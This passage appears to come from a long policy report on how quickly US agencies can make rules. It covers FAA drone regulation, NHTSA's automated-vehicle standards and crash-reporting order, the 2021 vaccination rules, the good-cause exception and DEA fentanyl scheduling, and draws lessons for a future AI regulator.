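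The D.C. Circuit agreed with Taylor on 19 May 2017. Writing for the court in *John Taylor v. Michael Huerta*, Kavanaugh (2017) said that "statutory interpretation does not get much simpler". The registration rule did more than enforce an old law, because it created new duties and penalties for people who previously had no dealings with the FAA. Kavanaugh accepted that registration might improve safety to some degree, but held that this could not override the text of section 336. He added that Congress was free to change the law.

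A federal appeals court vacated the FAA's registration rule as it applied to model aircraft, 17 months after the agency had issued it. The FAA lacked the legal authority to require hobbyists to register, and more public comment or better analysis could not have provided it. The agency could only encourage them to register voluntarily.

Congress restored the vacated rule in December 2017, less than seven months after the ruling, with one sentence in the annual defence act. The sentence, which Rupprecht Law quotes, took effect on the day the act became law. Congress didn't need to invite comments, send a draft to OIRA or wait 30 days.

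The statute was clearly quicker than a rule here, but the task was easy for Congress. The FAA had already written the text and built the registration website, and the defence act, which passes every year, was a convenient bill to amend. Congress had also created the obstacle, section 336, in 2012 and did not repeal it until October 2018.

Taylor had defeated a rule that Congress had forbidden, but lost a challenge to Part 107 in July 2018. In that case the FAA could rely on section 333, in which Congress had told it to set safety requirements for drones. Garland found that section 333 plainly covered recreational drones that section 336 did not protect.

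An AI agency could easily end up where the FAA was in 2017. Suppose a statute exempts every model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, and a smaller model then turns out to be dangerous. The agency might write a rule to cover that model within two months, but a court would probably strike it down, and only the legislature could change the exemption.

### Does safety justify the delay?

A drone that hits a helicopter could kill everyone on board, so the FAA has good reason to be careful. DOT OIG (2016) noted that reports of drone sightings, mostly from pilots, had risen to more than 100 a month. Crop dusters, small planes and helicopters, some without equipment to broadcast their position, often fly below 500 feet, where drones also fly.

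GAO's report shows that drones still lack a reliable way to detect other aircraft. Most drones with waivers do it by receiving ADS-B, a radio signal that gives an aircraft's GPS position. They can't detect an aircraft that isn't transmitting, and hills can block the signal. Cameras have trouble distinguishing aircraft from birds, microphones pick up wind and traffic, and ground radar is hard to move. The FAA has written standards for a simpler beacon that aircraft exempt from ADS-B could carry, but no manufacturer has produced one, partly because of the development cost.

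The FAA's proposed Part 108 would give drones priority over crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position, except near airports, in the busiest controlled airspace and over the most crowded areas. More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments discussed this idea, and many said it would be confusing or impractical. The agency had refused to extend the original 60-day comment period, but in January 2026 it reopened comments for 14 days to ask which position-broadcasting beacons existed and how soon pilots could buy them (FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026)). Caution seems justified here because a mistake could cause a collision.

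Safety is a much weaker excuse for publishing the proposal late. A proposed rule doesn't authorize any drone flights, and the public comments on it help an agency find its mistakes. The advisory committee had recommended a similar change to the right-of-way rules in March 2022. If the FAA had published a proposal in 2023, it could have asked its questions about beacons more than two years earlier.

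The FAA also made limited use of the extra time. Its BEYOND test programme, which began in 2020, recorded 48,383 flights beyond line of sight by 2024. According to the inspector general's audit, operators made fewer than 763 of them without a human observer watching the sky. The FAA could learn the most about routine long-distance operations from those flights. The true number may be higher, because one operator said the FAA had wrongly recorded its flights as having observers. The audit also found that the FAA was not using comprehensive flight data to inform its rules.

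Delay can also create safety risks. The 2018 audit warned that slow or unresponsive handling of waivers could lead more operators to fly without permission. It also found that the FAA had inspected few drone operators of any kind, so the agency could not be sure that they were obeying the rules or the terms of their waivers.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Drones and AI models pose some of the same problems for a regulator. Companies find new uses faster than the agency can write rules for them, and the agency depends on those companies for much of its evidence. Detailed technical requirements become outdated quickly in both fields. At FAA listening sessions in January 2026, some industry representatives asked for rules that set a required level of performance and left the choice of technology open. A duty to test AI models with the best available methods takes the same approach.

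The most important difference between drones and AI is what companies may do while an agency is still writing its rules. A company may not fly a drone out of sight without the FAA's permission, so a late rule holds back the industry and leaves the public about as safe as before. A developer may release most frontier models unless a law forbids it, so a late AI rule does little to hold developers back and leaves any danger in place. The FAA's caution is therefore easier to defend, and an AI agency could not justify delay on the same grounds.

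Waivers would also be harder to use for AI. The FAA can approve one operator on one route, watch what happens and withdraw permission if something goes wrong. An AI regulator could similarly limit a new model to selected customers, but once a developer has published a model's weights (the files needed to run it), nobody can recall every copy.

By some measures, drones have also changed more slowly than frontier AI. The FAA expected the commercial fleet to grow from about 1 million at the end of 2025 to 1.18 million in 2029, a far slower rise than Epoch AI projects for training compute. Fleet size is a poor measure of what drones can do, however, and approvals for flights beyond line of sight grew about 22-fold in three years. Still, the basic danger of a low-altitude collision has changed little since 2012, so the FAA's safety research stays useful for years. An AI agency that took five years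 to write a rule would have to repeat much of its testing before it finished.

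## Automated vehicles, safety standards and reporting orders

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the Department of Transportation's road safety agency, took four years to adapt its crash-protection standards to cars without steering wheels. But in June 2021 it began requiring 108 companies to report crashes involving automated driving, simply by serving them with an order. It has amended that order three times.

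The law on cars also differs from the law on drones. Carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards and don't need NHTSA's approval before selling them. NHTSA wrote those standards for cars with human drivers, so a company that leaves out the brake pedal or the mirrors may be violating them. But no federal standard yet covers how well an automated system drives. Slow rulemaking therefore holds back unusual car designs, much as it does drones, but leaves companies largely free to put driving software on the road. Frontier AI developers mostly have the same freedom to release their systems.

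### The occupant-protection rule

NHTSA's *Occupant Protection for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (2022) gives the history of the first major rule. The agency asked in February 2018 which standards were obstacles to automated vehicles, and issued an advance notice in May 2019. It published a proposal on 30 March 2020 and the final rule on 30 March 2022. The rule took effect that September.

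The rule made modest changes. The old standards used terms such as "driver's seat" and "steering wheel", which do not apply to cars without manual controls. NHTSA reworded the standards so that a person in the front left seat of such a car would get the same crash protection as a passenger in the front right seat. It left out cars with rear-facing seats because it needed more research on them.

NHTSA received only 45 relevant comments, so their number can't explain the two years between the proposal and the final rule. The change of president in January 2021 may have contributed. Many commenters thought the rule was premature, and the agency's estimates partly support that view. NHTSA valued the savings in 2050 at about $2.5 billion if carmakers sold 5.8 million driverless vehicles that year, but at $60 million if such vehicles made up 1 percent of sales. The agency went ahead with the rule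 because companies were already showing prototypes.

In July 2026 NHTSA planned to reopen two of the standards covered by the rule, this time to deal with sun visors, according to Sidley's *The Department of Transportation’s 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026).

### Two withdrawn proposals

In January 2017 NHTSA proposed that all new cars and other light vehicles carry radios to communicate with each other. The Department of Transportation predicted that this would reduce the cost of crashes by $53 billion to $71 billion a year (FreightWaves, *NHTSA proposed rule aims to accelerate connected vehicle tech*). The radios would have had to use a short-range technology called DSRC or another technology that worked with it (National Law Review).

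NHTSA withdrew the proposal in November 2023, almost seven years later. In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; V2V Communications* (2023), it cited a newer communications protocol and a Federal Communications Commission decision about the radio band. If the predicted savings were roughly right, the delay was very expensive. But a quick final rule would have committed carmakers to a technology that soon had a rival. NHTSA might have avoided this problem by specifying what the messages had to achieve and letting carmakers choose the radio, although cars with incompatible radios could not have warned each other.

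Politics was probably a major reason NHTSA dropped AV STEP, a voluntary programme it had proposed on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office. Participating companies would have accepted reporting and disclosure duties in exchange for possible exemptions from safety standards (Crowell, *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). Public comments were due by 17 March 2025. NHTSA withdrew the proposal on 26 June 2026, saying that few companies would have joined and that safety advocates considered a voluntary programme too weak. The law firm Covington (2026) found the withdrawal unsurprising because the Trump administration had never advanced the proposal and had announced its own framework.

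### The 2025 framework and its unfinished rules

Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy announced that framework in April 2025. NHTSA published its first proposals under it about 11 months later, and by December 2026 it had proposed changes to six standards but finalized none. The Chinese-language article *美国无方向盘无踏板自动驾驶车辆联邦法规即将落地，特斯拉Cybercab合规路径将明确* (IT之家, 2026) reports that NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, said final rules would come soon.

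| Rulemaking | Proposed | Status on 3 December 2026 | Time since or from proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle-to-vehicle radio | January 2017 | Withdrawn November 2023 | 6 years and 10 months |
| Occupant protection | March 2020 | Final March 2022 | 2 years |
| AV STEP | January 2025 | Withdrawn June 2026 | 17 months |
| Gear display, windscreen defrosting and wipers | March 2026 | Not final | Over 8 months so far |
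| Tyre information label | April 2026 | Not final | 8 months so far |
| Brakes | June 2026 | Not final | 5 months so far |
| Lights | October 2026 | Not final | 6 weeks so far |
| Driving performance | No proposal | Early planning | None |

The six changes mostly remove requirements that make no sense without a driver. For example, a car that nobody can steer would no longer need windscreen wipers. Under the brake proposal, a driverless car would not need a brake pedal but would still have to stop within the same distance. NHTSA noted that the stopping-distance requirement doesn't test whether the car brakes at the right moment.

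Even simple changes have taken NHTSA a year. On 3 June 2026 it published 14 final rules that deleted obsolete text. One of them, *Removing Obsolete Directives From Phase-In Reporting Requirements* (2026), took 369 days from proposal to publication, six times the legal minimum for an ordinary rule, although NHTSA had received no comments on the changes. The agency published all 14 together, so this rule may have waited for the others.

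A standard for driving behavior is much further off. NHTSA wants to identify "behavioral competencies" for automated vehicles and test them in ways that are objective, practicable and repeatable. Stillman reports in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* that Morrison told Bloomberg a manufacturer must be able to know with certainty whether its vehicle passes. Replacing a compute threshold with a capability test would be similarly difficult, because AI models, like vehicles, encounter far more situations than an agency can test.

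Officials hope to finish the driving standard before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. On 30 July 2026, however, NHTSA announced a three-year, $5 million research consortium to gather data for it (Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026)). If the consortium runs for all three years, it will end about six months after the term does. Sidley doubts that the current administration will finish the standard.

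NHTSA could borrow from a United Nations regulation on automated vehicles, which the US delegation supported in June 2026 after about five years of drafting. But Covington notes that the regulation has no legal force in the United States until NHTSA completes its own rulemaking.

### The Standing General Order

While NHTSA worked on these rules, it used an older power to gather information about automated vehicles. The vehicle safety statute lets it order any person or company to send it reports or answer its questions. NHTSA issued Standing General Order 2021-01 under this power on 29 June 2021. The order went to 108 companies, including carmakers, software developers and ride-hailing firms, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). Before that, NHTSA had received timely notice of crashes from only a few, inconsistent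 sources, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2023) notes.

NHTSA apparently didn't need notice and comment because the statute authorised it to demand information by order, without writing a rule for everyone. The order names the companies it covers, and each company's duty begins when NHTSA serves it with the order. The order sets no new safety requirement for vehicles. NHTSA uses the reports to check whether companies are meeting their existing duty to keep their vehicles free of dangerous defects and recall those that aren't.

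That reasoning may have limits, because an order that covers more than a hundred companies and lasts for years looks much like a rule. A company could argue in court that NHTSA should have invited comments first. The agency may also prefer a firmer legal basis, since its 2026 agenda includes a proposed rule to codify most of the order.

NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) sets out the current crash-reporting duties for automated driving systems, which do all the driving at least some of the time, and "Level 2" systems, which steer and control speed while a human driver stays attentive. If either kind of system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact, a company must report any crash in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an air bag inflates, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. If the vehicle had an automated driving system,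 the company must also report a crash that requires a tow truck.

A company must report a serious crash within five days of learning of it. It must report some less serious crashes involving automated driving systems monthly, including those likely to have caused more than $1,000 in property damage. A company that fails to report on time or truthfully risks a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

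NHTSA has revised the order quickly. The first amendment took effect on 12 August 2021, 44 days after the original, but made no substantive change. The second, in 2023, adopted some changes that companies had requested and put into writing practices that had developed under the order. NHTSA issued the third on 24 April 2025, and it took effect 53 days later. It replaced the original 24-hour deadline for serious crashes with the five-day one.

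Because the order is easy to amend, it is also easy to weaken. Some observers expected NHTSA to repeal it when President Trump returned to office, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. The agency kept its basic structure but significantly relaxed some duties. The current version lasts three years and will lapse in April 2028 unless NHTSA renews or codifies it.

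The reports have led to at least one investigation. In May 2026 NHTSA began a preliminary evaluation of the automated driving company Avride after crashes in Texas. Staff had reviewed video and the company's reports under the order, and saw problems with how its cars changed lanes and responded to vehicles and stationary objects ahead. The data need careful reading because, as NHTSA warns, several companies may report the same crash and give different details.

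An agency with a similar power over AI developers could also name the companies that must report, so it would not need a compute threshold to define them. When a new company reached the frontier, the agency could serve it with the order within days. However, Congress would first have to grant the power, and the agency might overlook a little-known developer. Such orders also only collect information. NHTSA can learn from one that cars are hitting parked vehicles, but it needs a separate power to make the company fix the cars.

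### Recalls and exemptions

NHTSA's main power for that purpose is the recall, which it can use without first writing a standard for the faulty behaviour. Stillman reports that Waymo, the largest US robotaxi operator, recalled thousands of vehicles in 2026 after some drove through construction zones at speed. The company also suspended freeway driving. A recall can deal with a new problem quickly, but usually only after the problem has appeared on the road, and it does not bind other companies whose cars might have the same fault.

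NHTSA can also exempt a single company from its standards. Zoox, which builds robotaxis without manual controls, applied in September 2025 for an exemption from parts of eight standards. NHTSA sought public comments in March 2026, received more than a hundred, and granted the request on 30 July, about ten months after the application. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year for two years, according to Land Line's *Feds pave the way for more driverless vehicles* (2026). By December, NHTSA had proposed general changes to only four of the eight standards.

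The exemption comes with more supervision than a general rule would allow. As with drone waivers, NHTSA can issue limited operational authorisations for Zoox, learn from the results and expand them as the company's technology matures. The day after it approved Zoox's request, NHTSA used an interim final rule to let companies seek commercial exemptions for vehicles they had already built.

Tesla certified its Cybercab as compliant with the safety standards instead of applying for an exemption, although the car has no steering wheel, pedals or outside mirrors. In September 2026, the same week that Tesla opened its Cybercab service in Austin, NHTSA began an inquiry into how the company had justified the certification. Tesla had until 30 October to reply, and IT之家 found no further developments by 3 December. Tesla had meanwhile opened the service in Dallas and planned to start in Miami on 10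 December.

### Bills in Congress since 2017

Congress has tried to write a general law for automated vehicles for most of this period. The House passed the SELF DRIVE Act in 2017, but the Senate never voted on it. Members of the House Energy and Commerce Committee took up a new version in February 2026, and its sponsor, Bob Latta, said there was still no federal framework. They advanced the bill by 12 votes to 11 (Fox News' *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states*). It would require safety standards by September 2027 and override state laws.

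A narrower bill has had much more support. In May 2026 the House transportation committee voted 62 to 2 for the BUILD America 250 Act, a $580 billion transport bill with a section on driverless trucks (Mondaq's *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework For Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2026)). Despite that headline, only the committee had voted. Ogozalek's *Graves* (2026) reports that in July the committee's chairman did not expect the full House to consider the bill until after the August recess. The existing transport law was due to expire on 30 September.

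Neither bill contains the technical standard. The truck bill would give the Department of Transportation two years to write one, according to FreightWaves' *BUILD America 250 Act hands AV trucks a fed framework*. Companies would have to submit a "safety case", a documented argument that their trucks are at least as safe as those with human drivers. The bill would also make crash reporting similar to that under NHTSA's order a statutory requirement, so a future administration could not simply cancel it. This would add legal authority and permanence, but the industry would have to wait for Congress to pass the bill and then for the department to write the rule.

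Another House bill, the Motor Vehicle Modernization Act, would address delay by requiring NHTSA to review its standards every four years and decide on exemption requests within one year. The EPA's record on air quality reviews suggests that such deadlines work poorly unless someone is willing to sue.

### Drafting rules with AI

The Department of Transportation has also looked for a way to write rules faster. In January 2026 ProPublica reported, based on internal records and interviews with six employees, that the department planned to draft regulations with AI. At a demonstration the month before, staff had seen Google's Gemini produce a draft proposal in minutes. The draft lacked some legally required text, according to Auto Connected Car News' *USDOT Plans on Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) to Write Regulations* (2026).

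Officials apparently believed AI could do 80 to 90 percent of the work of writing regulations, and the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, suggested that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes (Ascher 2026, *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*). Zerzan also said the department did not need "the perfect rule" and wanted one that was "good enough" (Engadget, *Trump admin reportedly plans to use AI to write federal regulations*).

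Faster drafting could help where a shortage of staff time delays rules. An FAA official cited limited rulemaking capacity as a reason for the wait for Part 108. AI might also help staff sort thousands of comments. But the 60-day comment period, White House review and the wait before a rule takes effect would remain. Drafting is also unlikely to explain the 369 days NHTSA took to delete obsolete text after publishing the proposal. For the driving standard, the agency first needs tests that reliably distinguish safe systems from unsafe ones, and those require track time and data from real vehicles.

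The main objection is that drafting a rule includes deciding what it should require and why. Staff who write a brake standard have to work out which vehicles it covers, what it will cost and how a company could evade it. If they start from a finished text, they may check the wording and miss a bad assumption. Someone also has to understand the analysis well enough to defend it in court. Checking a long draft that carefully could take much of the time the department hopes to save.

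## Two vaccination rules of 2021 and the power to skip prior comment

Drafting a rule faster does not remove the comment period, but the good-cause exception lets an agency skip it. On 5 November 2021, two federal agencies issued COVID-19 vaccination rules without first taking comments, one for large employers and one for health-care staff. Ten weeks later, the Supreme Court blocked the employer rule and let the health-care rule stand. The agencies had acted equally fast, and the Court ruled differently mainly because of what Congress had authorised each to do.

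### The good-cause exception

An agency that uses this exception must briefly explain in the rule why prior comment would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest. Courts ultimately decide whether the reasons are good enough, and they read the exception narrowly, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2025).

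Comment is "unnecessary" when the public has little interest in a rule or the agency has no choice about its content, as when it copies a new statute into its regulations. The other two grounds mostly cover emergencies and overlap so much that agencies often claim both. After seven fatal helicopter accidents in Hawaii in nine months, a court let the FAA issue safety rules without waiting for comment. Courts expect specific evidence like this, and a general appeal to public safety isn't enough.

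An agency can also skip comment when announcing a rule in advance would cause harm. During the 1970s oil crisis, courts accepted that advance warning of a price freeze would set off a rush to raise prices. They have seldom extended the argument beyond price controls. In 1992 the D.C. Circuit rejected an energy regulator's claim that developers would rush through damaging construction projects before stricter permit rules took effect. The regulator had no evidence for this, and the court pointed out that companies plan such projects long in advance.

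Courts usually don't let an agency skip prior comment because of urgency that it could have foreseen or that it caused by waiting. They have counted delays of six to eight months against agencies that then claimed an emergency, and the FAA lost a case after waiting two years to issue emergency rules. Neither a deadline set by Congress nor a shortage of staff is enough by itself. But in a 1984 case, the D.C. Circuit accepted the two together because three full-time employees had to write several rules in a short time under a complicated new law.

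An agency that invokes good cause to skip the comment period can also skip the 60-day wait before a major rule takes effect, although agencies don't always observe that wait anyway. GAO (2026) found that they set effective dates earlier than the wait allows for 119 of the 462 major rules issued between January 2021 and January 2025. An agency that invokes good cause also avoids the small-business analysis required by the Regulatory Flexibility Act, which applies only to rules that begin with a proposal.

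When agencies skip prior comment on an important rule, most issue an interim final rule and promise to answer later comments in a final version. Some courts used to give these late comments no weight, or asked the agency to prove that it had kept an open mind. In *Little Sisters of the Poor* (2020), the Supreme Court rejected both approaches and treated a request for comments on an interim rule much like one on a proposed rule. An agency that answers the comments and issues a final version is now fairly safe from a procedural challenge.

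### Emergency standards for workplaces

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 gives OSHA, the workplace safety agency, a separate power to issue an "emergency temporary standard" that takes effect on publication, without notice, comment or a hearing. OSHA must show that employees face "grave danger" from a harmful substance or a new hazard, and that the standard is necessary to protect them. The emergency standard also serves as the proposal for a permanent one. The statute tells OSHA to finish the permanent standard within six months, a demanding schedule for an agency that took 19 years to finish its silica rule.

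OSHA had used the power only nine times before COVID-19, by the Supreme Court's count. Opponents challenged six of those emergency standards in court, and judges upheld only one of the six in full. In June 2021 OSHA issued another emergency standard, to protect health-care workers who might treat COVID-19 patients.

### The same ten weeks in court

On 9 September 2021 President Biden announced that OSHA would require employers with at least 100 staff to have them vaccinated or tested weekly. OSHA published the standard 57 days later. It covered about 84 million workers, and those who chose testing also had to wear masks at work. Staff who always worked alone at home or outdoors were exempt, but OSHA estimated that only 9 percent of landscapers and groundskeepers worked exclusively outside. An employer that wilfully broke the rule could be fined up to $136,532.

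The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published its rule the same day, as an interim final rule based on good cause. Hospitals, nursing homes and other facilities had to ensure their staff were vaccinated, with medical and religious exemptions, or risk losing payments from Medicare and Medicaid, the federal health programmes for older, disabled and poorer people.

Opponents sued over both rules. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, soon stayed OSHA's standard. The cases against the standard then moved to the Sixth Circuit, where the judges split eight to eight on whether the full court should hear them first (*BST Holdings, LLC v. OSHA*, 2021). A three-judge panel lifted the stay two days later. Meanwhile, district courts in Missouri and Louisiana blocked the HHS rule, and the government took its case to the Supreme Court on 16 December (Supreme Court docket).

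| Date | Days after publication | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5 November 2021 | 0 | OSHA and HHS publish their rules |
| 29 November | 24 | The Missouri court blocks the HHS rule |
| 13 December | 38 | The Eighth Circuit refuses to lift that order |
| 16 December | 41 | The government asks the Supreme Court to lift it |
| 17 December | 42 | The Sixth Circuit lifts the stay on OSHA's standard |
| 7 January 2022 | 63 | The Supreme Court hears both cases |
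| 13 January 2022 | 69 | The Court stops OSHA's standard and revives the HHS rule |

After the Sixth Circuit's decision, OSHA told employers to have a policy by 10 January and to begin testing by 9 February (JD Supra, 2022). Employers were therefore under the main duty for three days before the Supreme Court's order. That order came 126 days after the President's announcement, slightly longer than the legal minimum for a major rule made with notice and comment. OSHA could hardly have finished an ordinary rule in that time, but its fastest procedure still produced almost no enforceable law.

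### Why one rule fell and the other stood

In *National Federation of Independent Business v. Department of Labor* (2022), the Supreme Court held that OSHA had probably exceeded its authority. Congress had empowered OSHA to set "occupational" safety standards, but people can catch COVID-19 at home, in schools and at sporting events as well as at work. Under the major questions doctrine, the Court expected Congress to speak clearly before an agency used a power of such economic and political significance. It accepted that OSHA could regulate jobs in which the virus posed a special danger. The Court did not decide whether COVID-19 was a grave danger or whether the standard was necessary, so OSHA lost on a ground that would have applied even after years of public comment. The FAA's registration rule for hobby drones had failed for much the same reason.

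OnLabor's *How Not to Read the OSH Act* disputes this reasoning. It argues that the statute's definition of a standard refers to "safe or healthful employment and places of employment", which describes what OSHA should protect rather than where a danger must come from. On that reading, OSHA can regulate a virus that spreads at work even if it also spreads everywhere else. But Justice Gorsuch argued in a concurring opinion that OSHA's earlier emergency standards had dealt with hazards found especially in workplaces, such as asbestos (Reason's *In the Case That Blocked OSHA's Vaccine Mandate, the Justices Disagreed*).

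The HHS rule fit its statute more closely. In *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), the Court noted that Congress had let the department set conditions it finds necessary for patients' health and safety. HHS already required hospitals to control infections, and Missouri's lawyer conceded that the department could make staff wear gloves and wash their hands. The Court thought requiring vaccination went further than these measures but was the same kind of regulation.

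The Court then had to decide whether HHS had good cause. HHS had found that acting before winter would significantly reduce infections, hospital admissions and deaths. The majority considered this finding specific enough, though Justice Alito objected in dissent. It also held that the two months HHS spent preparing a 73-page rule were not a delay that undermined the emergency. HHS could consult the states during the later comment period, and because it had issued no proposal, it did not have to analyse the effect on small rural hospitals.

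The vote for the HHS rule was five to four, with Justices Thomas, Alito, Gorsuch and Barrett dissenting (SCOTUSblog's *Biden v. Missouri*). Justices Breyer, Sotomayor and Kagan dissented in the OSHA case. Only Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Kavanaugh were on the winning side in both, so a change of mind by either could have spared hospitals from complying. Both decisions were provisional, because they settled only whether the rules could operate during the lawsuits. The appeals court later cancelled the Missouri injunction. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (2022) defended that outcome when Missouri asked the Supreme Court to intervene again.

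### How often agencies skip comment

In August 2026, GAO reported that agencies had issued 1,177 major rules between January 2013 and January 2025, including 128 (11 percent) issued as interim final or direct final rules without a prior proposal. Agencies cited good cause for 82 of the 116 interim final rules. For most of the rest, they relied on other exceptions in the APA or on separate statutes. Agencies issued no more than ten such major rules in ordinary years, but issued 45 in 2020 and 24 in 2021.

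In a 2012 study, GAO found that agencies had issued about 35 percent of major rules from 2003 to 2010 without first publishing a proposal, according to the Congressional Research Service. The figure in the newer study, 11 percent, is lower partly because that study counted only rules that agencies had labelled interim final or direct final. Interim final rules alone fell from roughly 15 percent of major rules to 10 percent.

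Agencies gave expected costs and benefits for 85 of the 128 rules. Almost all the rules without this information were issued during the pandemic. Before it, 38 of 41 interim final rules included the information, compared with 18 of the 55 that responded to COVID-19. Thirty of those 55 set up or adjusted a single loan programme for small businesses, and none of them included it. Of the other 25, 18 did. GAO did not judge the quality of the analysis, so these figures show only that agencies in a hurry can usually publish an estimate.

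Many interim rules become permanent because agencies never finalize them. Agencies invited comments on all but one of the 116 interim rules and received them on 109, but never finalized 64 of the rules. When they did issue a final rule, they nearly always recorded how they had considered the comments. If an agency set a compute threshold by interim rule and never returned to it, the hastily chosen number would stay in force.

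### Repeals without comment since April 2025

On 9 April 2025 President Trump directed agencies to use the good-cause exception to repeal regulations they considered unlawful under recent Supreme Court decisions. The theory is that comment is unnecessary because an agency has no lawful choice but to repeal. Few agencies had relied on this theory by June 2026, according to *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026), a paper from Harvard's environmental law programme.

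The precedents are mostly against repealing rules without comment. In 1982 the D.C. Circuit said that the public should be able to comment on whether a regulation is defective. In 2020 the same court let the Interior Department withdraw rules without comment, but only because judges had already struck them down. A ruling from early 2026 gives the administration some help. In that case, the D.C. Circuit excused an agency's thin explanation for changing its position because the court agreed that the law left the agency no discretion. Hart-Curran and Kranz doubt that this ruling would cover a repeal in which the agency had even a small choice, such as whether to keep part of the rule.

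A President's order has not been an adequate substitute for reasons either. In December 2025 a federal court in Massachusetts rejected a pause on wind energy permits because the agencies' main explanation was that the President had directed it. The Department of Energy used similar reasoning when it published its repeal of a showerhead rule six days after the President ordered the repeal. Nobody sued, perhaps because almost all showerheads already met the old limit.

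Changes to deadlines have been harder to stop. In July 2025 the EPA used an interim final rule to give oil and gas companies more time to cut methane emissions. Environmental groups sued, but the agency issued a final version in December, and the D.C. Circuit dismissed the first case as moot without deciding whether the agency had good cause. The companies had gained four months by then. In a similar dispute over steel plants, the court combined the challenges to the interim and final rules and heard argument in May 2026. Its decision, still pending in mid-June, may show whether an agency can always avoid review by replacing an interim rule with a final one.

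The Union of Concerned Scientists (2025), an advocacy group, examined rules from six agencies in the administration's first six months. According to Hart-Curran and Kranz, it found that the agencies issued about 31 percent of final rules without notice and comment. That is lower than GAO's figures for 2003 to 2010, which were 35 percent for major rules and 44 percent for other rules. The change seems to be more in the reason some agencies give for skipping comment than in how often they skip it.

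### Would a jump in AI capability qualify?

Suppose Congress has let an agency set the compute threshold for frontier models. Tests in March show that a new model well below the threshold can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen. In May the agency lowers the threshold by interim final rule.

The agency would have a strong case for skipping prior comment. A test result about one ability in one model is specific evidence, arguably more specific than the forecast of a bad winter that the Supreme Court accepted from HHS. The agency would also have acted in about two months, as HHS did. And a proposal might cause harm, because a developer who read it could irrevocably publish a similar model's weights before the rule applied. A company can release weights in a day, so the risk is more like a rush to raise oil prices than a rush to build pipelines. The agency would still need evidence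 that developers were likely to publish early. The Ninth Circuit has warned that advance notice of almost any rule prompts some people to act early, so if this were enough, agencies would rarely need to take comments.

Opponents would answer that the agency should have anticipated the problem. Researchers have documented rapid progress for years, and lawyers already expect any fixed compute threshold to go out of date. An agency that watches this happen for two years and then declares an emergency looks much like the FAA in the case it lost. If rapid progress alone were good cause, an AI regulator might never have to take comments.

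Each argument is right about a different kind of rule. The general trend in AI capability is foreseeable, so an agency probably could not justify skipping prior comment for a routine update that keeps a threshold current with the frontier. But an agency cannot predict from the trend which model will acquire which dangerous skill, or when. It would therefore have a fair chance of justifying a narrow rule without prior comment if the rule addressed a documented danger and the agency moved quickly once it had the evidence.

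Raising a threshold to exempt harmless models would be harder to justify as an emergency. In 2012 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the EPA could not skip comment to spare an engine maker the cost of complying, because nearly every rule imposes costs on someone. Good cause is therefore more useful for lowering a threshold, and the White House's 28-day review track for raising one.

The power to skip prior comment does not help an agency that lacks authority over AI models. OSHA could perhaps issue an emergency standard for an AI system that made warehouse robots dangerous to nearby workers. It could not easily use the same power against a model that might help someone release a pathogen, because that danger, like COVID-19, extends well beyond the workplace.

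Congress can avoid disputes over good cause by authorising quick rules directly. It told the Small Business Administration to issue its pandemic loan rules without prior comment, and 14 of those 30 rules relied on that instruction alone. It has also created an emergency power to control new drugs, and has exempted export controls on chips from the APA's comment procedure. The Congressional Research Service advises clear wording, because courts have sometimes struggled to tell whether a statute displaces the APA's requirements.

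A time limit could deal with interim rules that agencies never revisit. One recent bill, the Regulatory Accountability Act, would have made emergency interim rules expire after 180 days unless the agency began ordinary rulemaking. Under such a limit, an agency could set a compute threshold immediately but would have to open it to comment within six months. Epoch AI projects that the largest training runs would roughly double in size in that time.

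## Fentanyl-related substances, from temporary order to statute

In 1984 Congress created an emergency power to ban new drugs temporarily. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) used this power in February 2018 to ban a whole class of chemicals related to fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, 39 days after publishing its plan. The order could last no more than three years, but Congress extended it ten times before replacing it with a permanent law nearly seven and a half years after the DEA issued it.

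### How chemists get around a list

The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs into five schedules. Schedule I, the strictest, covers drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use, which people may handle only for approved research. Fentanyl is in Schedule II because doctors use it for severe pain. GAO's *Synthetic Opioids* (2021) puts fentanyl at 50 to 100 times the potency of morphine, and carfentanil, a chemical relative, at about 10,000 times.

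Congress and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) have mostly listed drugs by name. A chemist can get around such a list by slightly altering a banned molecule, since the new one may affect the body in much the same way. Between 2015 and early 2018, the DEA issued eight temporary orders covering 17 relatives of fentanyl. Each time, manufacturers abroad switched to new variants, which traffickers sold in the United States as supposedly legal, according to the DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2018).

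Those variants were often illegal anyway. A 1986 law lets prosecutors treat an unlisted drug as a Schedule I substance if it is meant for human consumption and closely resembles a listed drug in structure and effect. But they have to prove the resemblance in every case, usually with several expert witnesses, and juries can reach different conclusions about the same substance.

### Temporary scheduling

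The DEA can add a drug to the schedules permanently through formal, trial-like rulemaking. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) must first assess the drug against eight factors, including its effects on the body and the risk of dependence. If HHS recommends against controlling the drug, the DEA may not schedule it.

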